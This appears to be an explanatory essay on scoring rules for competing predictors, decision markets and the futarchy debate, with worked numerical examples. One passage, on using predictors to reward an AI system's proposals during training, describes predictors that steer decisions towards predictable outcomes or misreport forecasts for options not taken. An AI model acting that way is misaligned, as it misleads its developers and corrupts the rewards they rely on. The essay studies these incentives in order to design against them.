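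The predictor may not even have to lie to control what the diner eats. Suppose the pizza has a 50% chance of pleasing the diner. If the forecast for the burger is 60%, the diner looks for a good burger place and enjoys the meal 60% of the time. If the forecast is 10%, the diner wouldn't bother looking, and would enjoy a burger from the nearest stand 10% of the time. Either forecast would be correct if the diner chose the burger, but the first leads the diner to choose the burger and the second leads to pizza.

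Competition helps in this case if the diner follows the optimistic rule and picks the restaurant according to the better forecast. If both predictors say 10%, either can switch to 60%. The diner then goes to the good burger place, where the 60% forecast is right and the 10% forecast is wrong, so the predictor that switched scores 0.751.

But there may be no correct forecast to switch to. If a high forecast made the diner careless and a low one made the diner careful, every forecast for the burger could be wrong, just as every forecast was wrong for the intensive care unit.

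The solution is to describe the options in more detail. "A burger" leaves more room for influence than "a burger from this restaurant", which leaves more room than a particular item on its menu. But each added detail makes the list longer. Ten kinds of food, ten restaurants for each and ten dishes at each restaurant make 1,000 options.

### Searching a long list

A decision maker that goes through 1,000 options one by one, keeping the better of two each time, makes 999 comparisons. Hudson shows that about ten are enough. The decision maker splits the list in half and asks the predictors what will happen if it continues the search in the first half, and what will happen if it continues in the second. It picks the half with the better forecast and repeats the process until one option is left. A million options take about 20 comparisons.

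Suppose option A has a 50% chance of success, B 25%, C 40% and D 10%. The decision maker first compares the pair A and B with the pair C and D.

We can work out what the predictors should report by backward induction, starting from the last round. If only A and B are left, the decision maker faces an ordinary choice between two options, so by the main theorem it will take A. If only C and D are left, it will take C. The predictors can work this out in the first round, where keeping A and B leads to a 50% chance of success and keeping C and D leads to a 40% chance. Each pair is therefore equivalent to its better member, and the first round is also an ordinary choice between two options. The decision maker keeps A and B, and then takes A. The same reasoning extends to a list of any length.

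A forecast in an early round affects which questions the decision maker asks later, but a predictor cannot raise its expected score by steering the search. Each predictor's expected score is zero in every later round, whichever half the decision maker keeps.

Hudson's proof assumes that nothing is added to the zero-sum scores. If the designer paid a fee for every round, the predictors could have a reason to prolong the search. When three options are split into two groups, for example, choosing the group with one option ends the search, while choosing the group with two leads to another paid round. The designer can avoid this by paying one fee for the whole search.

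The splits can follow the natural structure of the decision. A diner might first choose a kind of food, then a restaurant and then a dish, adding a detail each round. If the decision maker always takes the better half, how it divides the list doesn't affect the result.

How the options are paired can matter if the decision maker sometimes picks the worse half on purpose. Suppose it does so 10% of the time in each round. If it pairs A with B and C with D, it ends up with D, the worst option, 1% of the time. If it pairs A with D and B with C, it ends up with D 9% of the time, because D shares a half with A, the best option.

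#### Starting from a forecast of the choice

Hudson also describes a shortcut that needs only one comparison, however long the list of options is. The decision maker first asks a predictor which option the decision maker will choose, and scores this forecast in the ordinary way rather than against a rival's. It then asks the competing predictors to compare the named option with the rest of the list.

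With the four options above, the predictor should name A. The decision maker compares A, at 50%, with continuing the search among B, C and D, which would lead to C, at 40%. It therefore chooses A and stops searching.

The first forecast is about the decision maker's own choice, but it can't make itself come true, because the decision maker chooses A whatever the predictor names. Naming A is therefore the only correct forecast. If the predictor names C, for example, the decision maker compares C, at 40%, with the rest of the list, which now includes A and so is at 50%. It then rejects C, continues the search and ends up with A.

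#### What the counts leave out

These numbers include only the decision maker's comparisons. To forecast what will happen if the search continues among 500 options, a predictor has to know which one the decision maker would eventually take, so it must identify the best option on the list before the first comparison. The shortcut moves the work of searching from the decision maker to the predictors, and the work may be just as large. Somebody also has to draw up the list, and the search can't find options that aren't on it.

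The predictors also need to know the decision maker's preferences. A forecast for a particular dish at a particular restaurant can be accurate without that knowledge, but a forecast for "Italian food" depends on which Italian dish the diner would pick. Comparing even two forecasts can be hard if each covers thousands of possible outcomes.

Mistakes in early rounds can eliminate the best option. If both predictors overlook A in the four-option example, they put the first pair at 25% and the second at 40%. The decision maker then discards A without seeing a forecast for it, and ends up with C. Under the optimistic rule, one predictor that notices A can prevent this by putting the first pair at 50%.

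## What predictors say about the options not taken

When two predictors compete under the optimistic rule, the decision maker ends up with the best option and an honest forecast for it. It also has a forecast for every other option. How far it can trust those depends on which of these claims holds:

- A predictor can't gain by misreporting an option that the decision maker won't take.
- A predictor can't misreport such an option by more than a certain amount without giving its rival something to exploit.
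- A predictor lowers its expected score if it misreports such an option at all.

The main theorem directly shows only that a predictor gains nothing by lying. The forecast for an untaken option doesn't enter the score, so a predictor has no reason to lie about it or to get it right. In an online discussion of the 2023 post, one commenter imagined a choice between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud. A predictor knows that nobody will pick the mud, so it will probably put little effort into working out what eating mud would be like.

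Boeken and colleagues call a set of forecasts observationally correct if it is right about every option the decision maker might take, and counterfactually correct if it is right about every other option. The forecasts themselves influence which options the decision maker might take, and so which options each term covers.

### How large a lie can be

Hudson points out that if a predictor lies drastically about an untaken option, its rival can overstate the option so that the decision maker takes it, and still win because the rival's forecast is less wrong. Hudson's paper doesn't give figures for how large the lie can be before this works, but they can be calculated for the running example.

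Suppose both predictors truthfully put A at 50%, but one puts B at 5% when its true probability is 25%. If the rival puts B just above 50%, the decision maker chooses B. The rival's forecast is also false, but its error is only 0.131, compared with 0.225 for the 5% forecast. The rival therefore expects to gain 0.094, so a 5% forecast for B can't be part of an equilibrium.

This attack works whenever the other predictor's error on B is above 0.131. A forecast *b* for B is safe from it if

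0.25 ln *b* + 0.75 ln(1 − *b*) ≥ ln 0.5,

which holds for any *b* between about 8% and 50%. A forecast above 50% would lead the decision maker to take B, and the rival could then profit by telling the truth. Every forecast from 8% to 50% can therefore survive in equilibrium. Put another way, a predictor's forecast for B has to be at least as accurate as the claim that B is as good as A.

Under the quadratic score, the error depends only on the distance from the truth. The rival's forecast of 50% is 25 points too high, and a forecast of 0% is 25 points too low, so even 0% is safe. The safe range is then 0% to 50%, which puts no limit on understatement.

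The limit is tighter when the options are closer together. With A still at 50%, the possible forecasts for B are:

| True chance for B | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 40% to 50% | 40% to 50% |
| 25% | 8% to 50% | 0% to 50% |
| 10% | 0.1% to 50% | 0% to 50% |

A decision maker can also use the limit to work out from the forecasts how high an option's true chance of success could be. If the forecasts under the logarithmic score are 50% for A and 25% for B, B's true chance is no higher than about 37%. In the hospital example, the options are so far apart that the limit barely restricts the forecasts. The hospital gives the extra care, and although the true risk of death without it is 90%, a predictor can report anything from 20% to above 99.9999%.

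The quadratic score is sometimes less permissive than the logarithmic score. Suppose success is worth 1 to the decision maker, failure is worth 0, and a third outcome, which neither option will bring about, would be worth 1,000. A rival can make B look better than A by giving this third outcome a chance of just over 0.025%, which hardly affects the accuracy of the rival's forecast. The other predictor then has to forecast B's chance of success to within about 1 percentage point under the logarithmic score and about 0.02 points under the quadratic score. Hudson notes that the best score for limiting these lies depends on the decision maker's preferences and on what the true probabilities are likely to be.

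Adding predictors loosens the limit on how far one of them can lie, because a predictor that exploits the lie gains only from the average error of its rivals. Under the logarithmic score, if two predictors are honest about B, a third can put B as low as 4%. If ten are honest, the liar can go down to about 0.06%.

Averaging two forecasts makes the limit stricter than the optimistic rule does. A rival that wants the decision maker to take B can now also understate A without hurting its score, because the decision maker won't take A. If the rival puts A at almost 0%, A's average falls to about 25%. Suppose the other predictor has put B at 30%. The rival can report B truthfully at 25%, which gives B an average of 27.5%, and profit from the other's mistake. If the other predictor has instead put B at 20%, the rival can put B just above 30%, which is a slightly smaller error than 20% under the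 logarithmic score. In the running example, only a forecast of exactly 25% is safe. If B's true chance were 10%, forecasts from 0.1% to 25% would be safe.

All these limits assume that the rival knows the truth about B and looks for a chance to exploit the lie. A rival that has studied B as little as the other predictor will not notice that chance.

### Taking an option in dispute

Hudson also describes a decision rule that makes honest forecasts strictly best for every option. If the predictors disagree about any options, the decision maker takes one of those. If they agree on every option, it takes the one that looks best.

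Suppose both predictors put A at 50%, but one puts B at 25% and the other at 20%. The decision maker takes B, and the predictor with the 20% forecast has an expected loss of 0.007.

Under this rule, the only equilibrium is for every predictor to report honestly on every option. As before, every predictor's expected score in an equilibrium is zero. If one predictor misreported an option, a rival could tell the truth about every option. The two would then disagree about at least one option, and the decision maker would take an option that somebody had misreported. The truthful rival would expect a score above zero, which is impossible in an equilibrium. Every predictor is therefore honest, so there are no disagreements and the decision maker takes A.

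With only one predictor, no deterministic rule can ensure honest forecasts about the options not taken, because the predictor can always change some untested forecast without changing the decision. With an honest rival, such a change affects the decision. If a predictor changes its forecast for B from 25% to 10% while its rival stays at 25%, the two disagree about B, and the decision maker takes B.

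The rule's weakness is that the predictors have to agree exactly. If each forecast contains an independent error of even a hundredth of a percentage point, the predictors disagree about every option. The rule then allows any choice, and Hudson treats the choice as random, unrelated to what the decision maker wants. In the running example, a random choice succeeds 37.5% of the time instead of 50%.

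The decision maker could take the best-looking option among those the predictors disagree about. This would help if they disagreed slightly about every option, but not if they agreed exactly about some. For example, if both predictors say that an established treatment cures 90% of patients, while one says that an experimental treatment cures 30% and the other says 31%, the patient would get the experimental treatment because it is the only one in dispute.

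Ignoring differences of less than, say, 2 points would solve this case. But it would also let predictors misreport by up to 2 points, and larger honest disagreements would still decide the matter.

The rule also lets a predictor manipulate the decision with very little loss of expected score. If it has an outside incentive to get B chosen, it only has to report 25.1% while its rival reports 25%. This lowers its expected score by less than 0.000003, compared with 0.131 under the optimistic rule.

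### Randomizing among acceptable options

Taking option B occasionally is a less fragile way to reward honesty about it. With a lone predictor, the decision maker would have to give every option, however bad, some chance of being chosen, and divide the score by that chance. Hudson proved that with competing predictors, the decision maker can randomize among only the options it finds acceptable.

Suppose the running example has another option, D, which succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise ends in disaster. The decision maker takes the best-looking option 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% equally among any others whose chance of success is within 30 percentage points of the best. If there are no such options, it always takes the best-looking one. If it knew the true probabilities, it would take A 99% of the time, B 1% of the time and D never.

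Hudson's result requires the decision maker to judge each option by its most favourable forecast, as under the optimistic rule. The way it randomizes must also meet three conditions, each about what happens when one predictor changes its forecast for one option:

1. If the forecast becomes more favourable, an option that had some chance of selection keeps some chance.
2. If the forecast becomes less favourable, no other option loses its chance entirely.
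3. If the option has no chance either before or after the change, the probabilities of all the other options stay the same.

The 30-point rule meets all three. A better forecast for B brings B closer to the top or puts it there, so B stays within the margin. A worse forecast for A can only lower the standard the other options must meet. If D is outside the margin before and after a change, it was never the best-looking option, so it affects neither the standard nor the division of the remaining 1%.

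When the first two conditions hold, every predictor is honest in equilibrium about every option that has a chance of being chosen. When the third also holds, the decision maker chooses each option with the same probability as it would if it knew the truth.

The predictors' incentives keep B in the draw. Suppose both put B at 15%, which is outside the margin. Either can bring it back within the margin by honestly reporting 25%. The decision maker then takes B 1% of the time, and on those occasions the honest predictor expects to gain 0.034. To bring D within the margin, a predictor would have to exaggerate D's probability to 20% or more, and it would then expect to lose at least 0.181 whenever the decision maker took D.

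With weighted exploration, a lone predictor could gain by changing which options were in the draw. When two honest predictors compete, each has an expected score of zero on every option, so neither gains by changing which options are in the draw or how likely they are. For the same reason, the decision maker doesn't have to divide scores by the probability of its choice, so it doesn't need to know the exact probabilities, and rare draws don't produce extreme scores.

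Without that division, the incentive to be honest about B is weak. A predictor that puts B at 15% against an honest rival loses 0.034 only when the decision maker takes B, so its average loss is about 0.0003. A predictor that calculates its expected score exactly will still prefer to be honest. But a system that learns from experience would need many rounds to detect the difference, and a very small outside interest could outweigh it.

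The decision maker must still take B when the draw selects it, but it has already judged B acceptable. It never has to take D in equilibrium. If a predictor exaggerated D's prospects by mistake, D could enter the draw, so a cautious decision maker might also keep a fixed list of options it will never take, whatever the forecasts. Such a list is compatible with all three conditions.

Chen and colleagues' proof that full support is necessary still stands, because Hudson's result doesn't make honesty about D strictly best.

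#### A rule that breaks the third condition

Suppose the decision maker is willing to take any option whose forecast is above the average forecast. The three options have true chances of success of 50%, 32% and 25%. The average is about 36%, so a decision maker who knew these chances would always take the first option.

Now suppose both predictors put the third option at 13%. The average falls to about 32%, just low enough for the second option to enter the draw. The decision maker then sometimes takes the second option, which it would never do if it knew the truth.

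Neither predictor can gain by correcting this error under the logarithmic score. If one reports the true 25% for the third option, that option stays out of the draw and the predictor gains nothing. To bring it into the draw, the predictor would have to report more than 41%, which is a larger error (0.056) than the other predictor's 13% (0.052), so the reports are an equilibrium. The third condition rules out such cases by preventing the forecast for an excluded option from affecting the others.

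The conditions allow some rules that never choose certain good options. For example, a decision maker might sort its options into categories and pick at random among the best option from each. The second-best option in one category then has no chance of being chosen, even if it is better than the best option in another. This rule still meets all three conditions, and it gives the decision maker an honest forecast for the best option in each category.

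### Why softmax is not enough for a lone predictor

Softmax is a common way of choosing at random that gives every option some chance and favours the better-looking ones. With a procedure like this, a single predictor will be honest about every option only if the decision maker also divides the score by the probability of its choice. The 2023 post suggests that the procedure is enough without this division.

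Suppose the decision maker gives each option a weight of e^(10*p*), where *p* is the reported chance of success, and chooses in proportion to the weights. The table compares honest reports in the running example with a lie that works well for a lone predictor:

| | Honest reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 50% | 6% |
| Forecast for B | 25% | 35% |
| Chance of taking B | 8% | 95% |
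| Expected score, unweighted | −0.683 | −0.630 |
| Expected score, weighted | −1.255 | −2.023 |

Without weighting, the lie pays, and the decision maker's chance of success falls from 48% to 26%.

Making the choice more random does not fully solve the problem. If a predictor slightly lowers its forecast for A, the loss in accuracy is proportional to the square of the change, while the shift in probability towards B is proportional to the change itself. For a small enough lie, the gain from the shift is therefore larger than the loss. Under any softmax rule, however random, some lie beats honesty unless the two options are equally predictable. With a fixed exploration rate, a small lie that leaves the options in the same order gains nothing, because it doesn't change the probabilities.

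With two predictors, softmax does work without weighting. If one predictor tells the lie in the table and the other is honest, the decision maker uses the more favourable forecasts, 50% for A and 35% for B. The decision maker then takes A about 82% of the time, and the liar's expected score is −0.613. Because softmax gives every option some probability of being taken, both predictors are honest about every option in equilibrium. But the decision maker must be willing to take any of the options, including D.

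### Who needs the other forecasts

Someone who only wants to choose well can ignore the forecasts for the options not taken, but others need the forecasts for every option. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts global temperatures under several scenarios of air pollution, even though at most one of them will happen. To justify the cost of extra care, a hospital might also want to know how many lives the care saves, which requires an accurate forecast of the risk without it.

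Hudson's main example is training another AI system to propose actions, the way a language model proposes ways to continue a text. The developers want to reward each proposal according to its results, but they can carry out only one in each situation. They can instead ask predictors what each proposal would lead to and base the rewards on the forecasts.

If the predictors steered towards predictable outcomes, the system would learn to propose actions that are easy to predict instead of actions the developers want. Training could also go wrong even if the predictors were honest about the chosen action. Suppose the system proposes A and B, and the developers carry out A. Under the optimistic rule and the logarithmic score, the forecast for B could be anywhere from 8% to 50%. At 50%, the system would get the same reward for proposing B as for proposing A, and could learn that they are equally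 good.

If the developers carry out option B 1% of the time, both predictors have a strict incentive to predict 25% for B, and the system gets the right reward for each proposal. In equilibrium, the developers never have to carry out D. They also learn that D is outside the margin, which Hudson considers useful in itself because they can give the system a low reward for proposing it.

The developers do not learn how bad D is, because its forecast could be almost anything below 20%. D may look the same as an option that succeeds 15% of the time. If the developers give every excluded proposal the same low reward, the rewards do not favor a harmless failure over a disaster. If they base the rewards on the forecasts instead, the differences in reward may not reflect real differences between the excluded proposals.

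Weighted exploration guarantees an accurate forecast of D, but randomizing among acceptable options does not. So for someone who needs that forecast, randomizing over every option and zero-sum scoring are not interchangeable, although Della Penna describes them as interchangeable modules for dealing with outcomes that nobody can observe.

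## How a decision market differs from a contest between predictors

Two predictors with the same knowledge stay honest when each profits only from the other's mistakes. Competition between traders in a decision market doesn't offer the same protection, even though there can be many more of them, because traders can profit from mistakes that no competitor has a reason to correct.

A decision market has one market for each option. In the solar and wind example, traders in the solar market buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the company invests in solar and makes a profit. A price of 67 cents represents a 67% chance of profit. When trading ends, the company chooses the option with the highest price, and the organizer cancels all trades in the other market and refunds the money.

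In most designs, traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and raises its price as traders buy. Chen and colleagues note that this is equivalent to traders taking turns revising a shared forecast, with each trader paid the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced.

### Profiting from a worse option

Suppose option X succeeds with probability 80% and option Y with probability 75%. X is correctly priced at 80 cents, but Y is priced at only 20 cents. The last trader knows the true probabilities.

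If this trader honestly raises Y's price to 75 cents, the decision maker takes X and cancels the trades in Y. The trader earns nothing, because X's price was already correct. If the trader raises Y's price to just above 80 cents, the decision maker takes Y and the trades stand.

Suppose the market maker raises the price by one cent for every hundredth of a contract that it sells. The trader then buys about 0.6 contracts at an average price of 50 cents, which comes to $0.30. It expects them to pay 0.6 × 0.75 = $0.45, so it gains about $0.15. It pays slightly too much for the last few hundredths, but it loses less on those than it gains on the earlier ones. The decision maker's chance of success falls from 80% to 75%.

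More trading would not necessarily correct the decision. A later trader who also knows the true chances earns nothing by lowering Y to 75 cents, because the decision maker then takes X and cancels that trade. The trader can earn about a tenth of a cent by also lowering X below 75 cents, but that leaves Y with the higher price. Another trader could then earn as much by restoring X's price, so the decision depends on who trades last.

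A trader can also profit by making a good option look bad. In Chen and colleagues' version of the solar and wind example, the last trader agrees with the market about wind but not about solar:

| Chance of profit | Market price | Trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If the trader corrects only the solar price, the company invests in wind. The trader has not improved the wind forecast, so it earns nothing. If it also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar, and the trader earns 2/9 under the quadratic score for correcting the solar price. The trader believes that its lie has reduced the company's chance of a profit from 40% to 33%.

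### Why no scoring rule fixes the market

With any strictly proper score, a trader's expected gain on the option taken is

error of the old price − error of the new price.

This is the formula for two competing predictors, with the old price in place of the rival's forecast. The outcome's predictability cancels here too, so a trader has no reason to favour an option just because it is easy to predict. The trader still has an incentive to favour the option whose old price was most wrong.

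Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule removes this incentive in every case if an automated market maker runs the market and the decision maker follows the max rule. Suppose X is the better option and its price is correct, while the price of Y is wrong. A trader who reports honestly earns nothing. A trader who pushes Y's price just above X's earns the error of Y's old price minus the error of the exaggerated price. The closer the two options' true chances are, the smaller the exaggeration has to be, so for any score that changes smoothly with the forecast, some pair of options is close enough for the lie to be profitable.

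Even the asymmetric rule that Othman and Sandholm found for a single predictor fails in a market. The rule works because an honest predictor earns more from better options, but a market subtracts the previous forecast's score, which removes that advantage.

The theorem is compatible with some decision markets rewarding honesty. If the prices of X and Y both started at 50 cents, a single trader who knew the true chances would expect a log score of 0.193 from honesty and only 0.131 from understating X to get Y chosen. But in the running example, where A succeeds with probability 50% and B with probability 25%, the same starting prices give the trader an expected score of 0 for honesty and 0.131 for understating A. The trader gains exactly as much by understating A as the lone predictor does, because the starting prices subtract the same amount from the trader's score whichever option the decision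 maker takes.

The theorem also applies to a trader who knows it is the last. Any other trader has to guess how later trades will change the decision. Even in an ordinary prediction market, where nobody acts on the prices, a trader who can return may profit by misleading the others and later correcting their mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore ask only that honesty be the best strategy for each trade considered on its own. Their randomized market achieves this, but only by giving every option some chance of being chosen.

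### The subsidy and the order of play

Unlike the scores in Hudson's contest, the traders' scores in a decision market don't add up to zero, because the market maker pays for their gains. When several traders revise a forecast in turn, each receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before it. The intermediate scores cancel in the total, so together the traders receive the score of the final forecast minus the score of the starting forecast. This total is the market maker's subsidy for information, and its size doesn't depend on how many traders take part.

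Traders also take turns, whereas Hudson's predictors report at the same time. Replaying the choice between X and Y can separate the two differences.

First, keep the subsidy but have two predictors report simultaneously. Both know the true chances, and the decision maker follows the optimistic rule. The table gives one predictor's expected log score when the other is honest and both report 80% for X:

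| Report for Y | Scored against starting prices of 80% and 20% | Scored against each other |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (true) | 0 | 0 |
| Just above 80% | +0.693 | −0.007 |

With the subsidy, exaggerating Y is profitable even though nobody moves last, because the starting price of 20% was a mistake that anyone could exploit. An honest rival makes no such mistake, so the same exaggeration loses when the predictors are scored against each other.

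If the subsidy is removed and the predictors take turns, the first to report can guarantee itself an expected score of at least zero by telling the truth. If it put Y at 20%, the second could push Y above 80% and gain 0.693 at its expense. To prevent this, the first must put Y at about 70% or higher. It must also be honest about X, and the decision maker chooses X. Taking turns does no harm here, so the subsidy causes the contest to fail.

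A market has only one current price per option, and the latest trader sets it. If the decision maker read only the second report, the second predictor could understate X, get Y chosen and still score zero. The optimistic rule prevents this because the first predictor's honest forecast keeps X in the lead.

Removing the market maker would not be enough to make traders honest either. If traders dealt only with each other, their earnings would sum to zero, but an uninformed trader willing to sell Y contracts at 20 cents would lose money on that mistaken price in the market maker's place. Honesty requires each trader to have a competitor with the same knowledge.

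### What it means that an option was chosen

Differences in knowledge cause a second problem, even for traders who don't want to steer the decision. A contract counts only if the decision maker takes its option, so its price estimates the chance of success given that the option is taken. This may differ from the chance of success that taking the option would cause.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 essay, made an early version of this argument with an example about a presidential election. In June 2025, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by Dynomight, restated it with a bent coin. Suppose you think the coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents to you. But if the seller will first scan the coin and refund you unless heads is more likely than tails, the contract is worth 60 cents, because your bet stands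 only if the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads.

In a decision market, the other traders take the place of the scanner. If they know things you don't, their pushing an option into the lead is evidence in its favor. It therefore makes sense to bid according to the estimate you would have after seeing that evidence, which can be well above your current one.

The effect can reverse the order of two options. One of Dynomight's coins lands heads 60% of the time. The other is a trick coin that always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it's heads. If you have to flip one now, the first coin is slightly better. But a trader who expects others to find out which way the trick coin lands should pay more for its contract. They will bid the contract up if the coin always lands heads, and it will pay, but if the coin always lands tails, they will bid the contract down and the trader will get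 a refund.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts solves this, as long as the organizer refunds every bet when the final price is too low. The argument resembles the one about two tables of forecasts. Two traders may agree about what happens when the bets stand and disagree only about what would have happened otherwise. Both then expect the same return from any given bid, so no payout can lead each to bid what they believe.

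Hudson's contest avoids the problem only under the assumption that the predictors have the same beliefs. If they do, and the decision depends only on their forecasts, they learn nothing new from the decision.

### The dispute over futarchy

Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets. Voters would choose a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt whichever policies market prices indicated would raise it. If Dynomight's criticism is correct, such a government could adopt a harmful policy because adopting it would be a sign of high national welfare.

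Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, tested the prediction by opening a market on the two coins and announcing that the nature of the trick coin would become public 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed the trick coin to about 90%, far above its 59% chance of landing heads.

This confirmed that early prices can mislead, but it did not show that the market would lead to a bad decision, because everyone would know which coin was better by the time the market closed. Flipping the trick coin if it always lands heads, and the ordinary coin otherwise, gives an 84% chance of heads overall.

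Dynomight then described a version in which the distortion lasts until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the secret comes out. In 100 out of 200 such markets, the market closes first and the organizer flips the trick coin, which lands heads 59 times. In the other 100, the secret comes out first, and the organizer flips the trick coin only in the 59 cases where it always lands heads. The trick coin lands heads in 118 of the 159 flips, so the contract is worth about 74 cents.

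Choosing the trick coin here lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But if the coin had only a 45% chance of being always-heads, its contract would still be worth about 62 cents, and the market would select it over a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that prices are badly biased in both versions and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He attributed the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. His remedy is to leave no time between the two. If the right moment to decide is uncertain, the organizer can hold a separate market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. The trick coin's contract would then cover only an immediate flip and would be worth 59 cents.

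Hanson had discussed the bias since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that it is rare, and that organizers can avoid it by letting the market make the decision directly or by letting insiders trade on what they know. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would have approved.

Another critic replied that putting the market in charge does not help when traders have private information about the state of the economy. The critic imagined a proposal for a bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, and the bull would lower it by 1. If traders expect the market to approve the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, approval is a sign of prosperity. The approval contract is then worth 89 and the rejection contract 60, so the market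 approves the bull.

A well-funded trader who knew the state of the economy and traded last could change these prices, but would not reliably get the bull rejected. In good times, the rejection contract is priced 40 too low, so the trader would gain most by getting the bull rejected. In bad times, the approval contract is priced 40 too high, so the trader would gain most by getting the bull approved. In both cases, the option with the most mispriced contract would be chosen, as in the choice between X and Y.

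If approval remained as likely as before, Hanson's random rejections would raise the value of the rejection contract only from 60 to about 61, because most rejections would still happen in bad times. A reader of Hanson's post suggested that the bets would have to be conditional on the decision being random. If the rejection contract paid only after a random rejection, it would be worth 90, and the bull would be rejected.

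*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* takes this idea further. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an option by what choosing it would indicate.) The organizer cancels all bets 99.9% of the time and can then use the prices to decide. Otherwise, it decides at random and the bets stand. Traders are rarely paid, however, so to make their research as worthwhile as an ordinary $10,000 subsidy would, the organizer has to offer $10 million, although it usually gets this back. The post argues that an insurer could cover the risk for little more than $10,000. Commenters objected that someone would still have to set the money aside, and that people trying to manipulate the prices would usually get refunds too.

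There is little evidence from working decision markets. After the coin experiment, Manifold users used a decision market to choose their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors. Their opponent committed to each move before trading opened and could bet in the market until 12 hours before the round ended. The users won 4–3, but a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

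Some cryptocurrency projects use decision markets to adopt proposals that traders expect to raise the price of the project's token. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how someone could get a proposal approved without creating matching value for token holders. The suggested defences include human reviewers, so the markets can't yet run safely without supervision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which cites Othman and Sandholm, still describes using such markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

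### Pairing the traders

Zero-sum scoring suggests a different kind of decision market, in which the organizer pairs traders who have the same knowledge and scores each by its own earnings minus its partner's. The subsidy cancels within each pair because both traders' earnings are measured from the same starting price. In the choice between X and Y, a trader who exaggerated Y while its partner was honest would lose 0.007 instead of gaining 0.693.

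Pairing removes the incentive to steer the decision towards an option with a bad starting price. It does not give a pair a way to interpret the trades of other pairs that have different information, so the choice of an option can still be evidence about that option.

Early in the project, Hudson concluded that decision markets become efficient once the organizer can pair off the traders. Hudson found this result trivial because an organizer who can find two people with the same knowledge can ask them for forecasts and score them against each other, and questioned why anyone would then want a market.

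## Rewarding good results instead of accurate forecasts

A decision maker who cannot find two predictors with the same knowledge can still get honest advice from one by paying it more when things go well. The theorem against relying on a lone predictor under the max rule covers only scores that treat success and failure alike.

### A bonus for success

Othman and Sandholm gave an example of such a score in 2010. If the predictor reports a probability *p* of success for the option taken, it receives

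- 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the option succeeds
- −*p*² if the option fails

This is the Brier score plus one point for success. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

*q*[1 − (1 − *p*)²] − (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

The second term is the penalty for a false forecast, which an honest predictor avoids. The first term, *q*², rises with the option's chance of success, so the predictor wants the decision maker to take the best option. In the running example, the bonus reverses the predictor's preference:

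| Report for A | Report for B | Option taken | Brier score | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | −0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| 50% (true) | 51% (false) | B | −0.2551 | −0.0051 |

In the hospital example, the predictor expects 0.64 if the patient gets the extra care and 0.01 if not, so it has no reason to misreport either risk.

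A smaller bonus would not always be enough. With half a point for success, an honest predictor expects −0.0625 from an option with a 25% chance and −0.04 from one with a 10% chance, so it prefers the worse option. Under the logarithmic score, no fixed bonus works for every pair of options, because near zero the honest expected score falls arbitrarily steeply as the chance of success rises. If every option has at least a 1% chance of success, a bonus of about 4.6 is enough.

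The bonus also protects the decision from a predictor with an outside interest better than zero-sum scoring does. Suppose B's true chance of success is 43% and A's is 50%. Under the rule with the bonus, a predictor that gets B chosen by understating A loses 0.065 in expected score. Under a zero-sum Brier score with an honest rival, it has to exaggerate B instead, and it loses only 0.0049. The zero-sum score penalizes it only for the inaccuracy, while the bonus makes it share the loss from the worse decision.

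A large enough outside interest can still outweigh the bonus, and the decision maker may not know how large that interest is. In the factory example, the firm could ask the manager to forecast demand and to say how much the expansion is worth to them. Cowgill shows that the firm can then base its decision on the answers, but it may have to pay the manager extra to answer both questions honestly.

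### Asking for a recommendation

When there are more than two outcomes, the decision maker needs a more general way to reward good results. Chen and colleagues suggest that a company offer a single expert a percentage of its profit and ask which option to take. The expert then wants what the company wants, so the company can follow the advice.

Chen and colleagues also consider a more general scheme, in which the expert recommends an option and forecasts its outcome, and the decision maker takes that option and scores the forecast. They work out which decision makers can find a scoring rule that always leads the expert to recommend an option the decision maker likes best.

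They prove that, with at least two options, such a rule exists exactly when some convex function gives a higher number to one distribution than to another whenever the decision maker prefers the first. The function must also have a supporting line or plane at every point, including the edges. Under a convex function, a mixture of two distributions never ranks above both of them.

The condition is necessary because the expert recommends the option with the highest expected score. Under any scoring rule, that score is a convex function of the true distribution. If no convex function matches the decision maker's preferences, the expert will sometimes have no reason to avoid a worse option. The condition is also sufficient, because Gneiting and Raftery's construction turns any convex function that does match them into a scoring rule under which an honest forecast's expected score equals that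 function.

Anyone who maximizes expected utility meets the condition, since a linear function is convex. Othman and Sandholm's rule also meets it, because ranking options by the square of their chance of success gives the same order as ranking them by the chance itself. Since the square is strictly convex, the expert also has a strict incentive to forecast the recommended option honestly.

The investor who rejects any risk of ruin above 5% does not meet the condition. Suppose this investor has three choices:

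| Investment | High return | Low return | Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Risky | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Middle | 47% | 50% | 3% |

The investor rejects the risky investment and likes the middle one best. But the middle one is an equal mixture of the other two, so a convex function can't give it a higher value than both. Therefore, no scoring rule of this kind gives the expert a strict incentive to recommend it.

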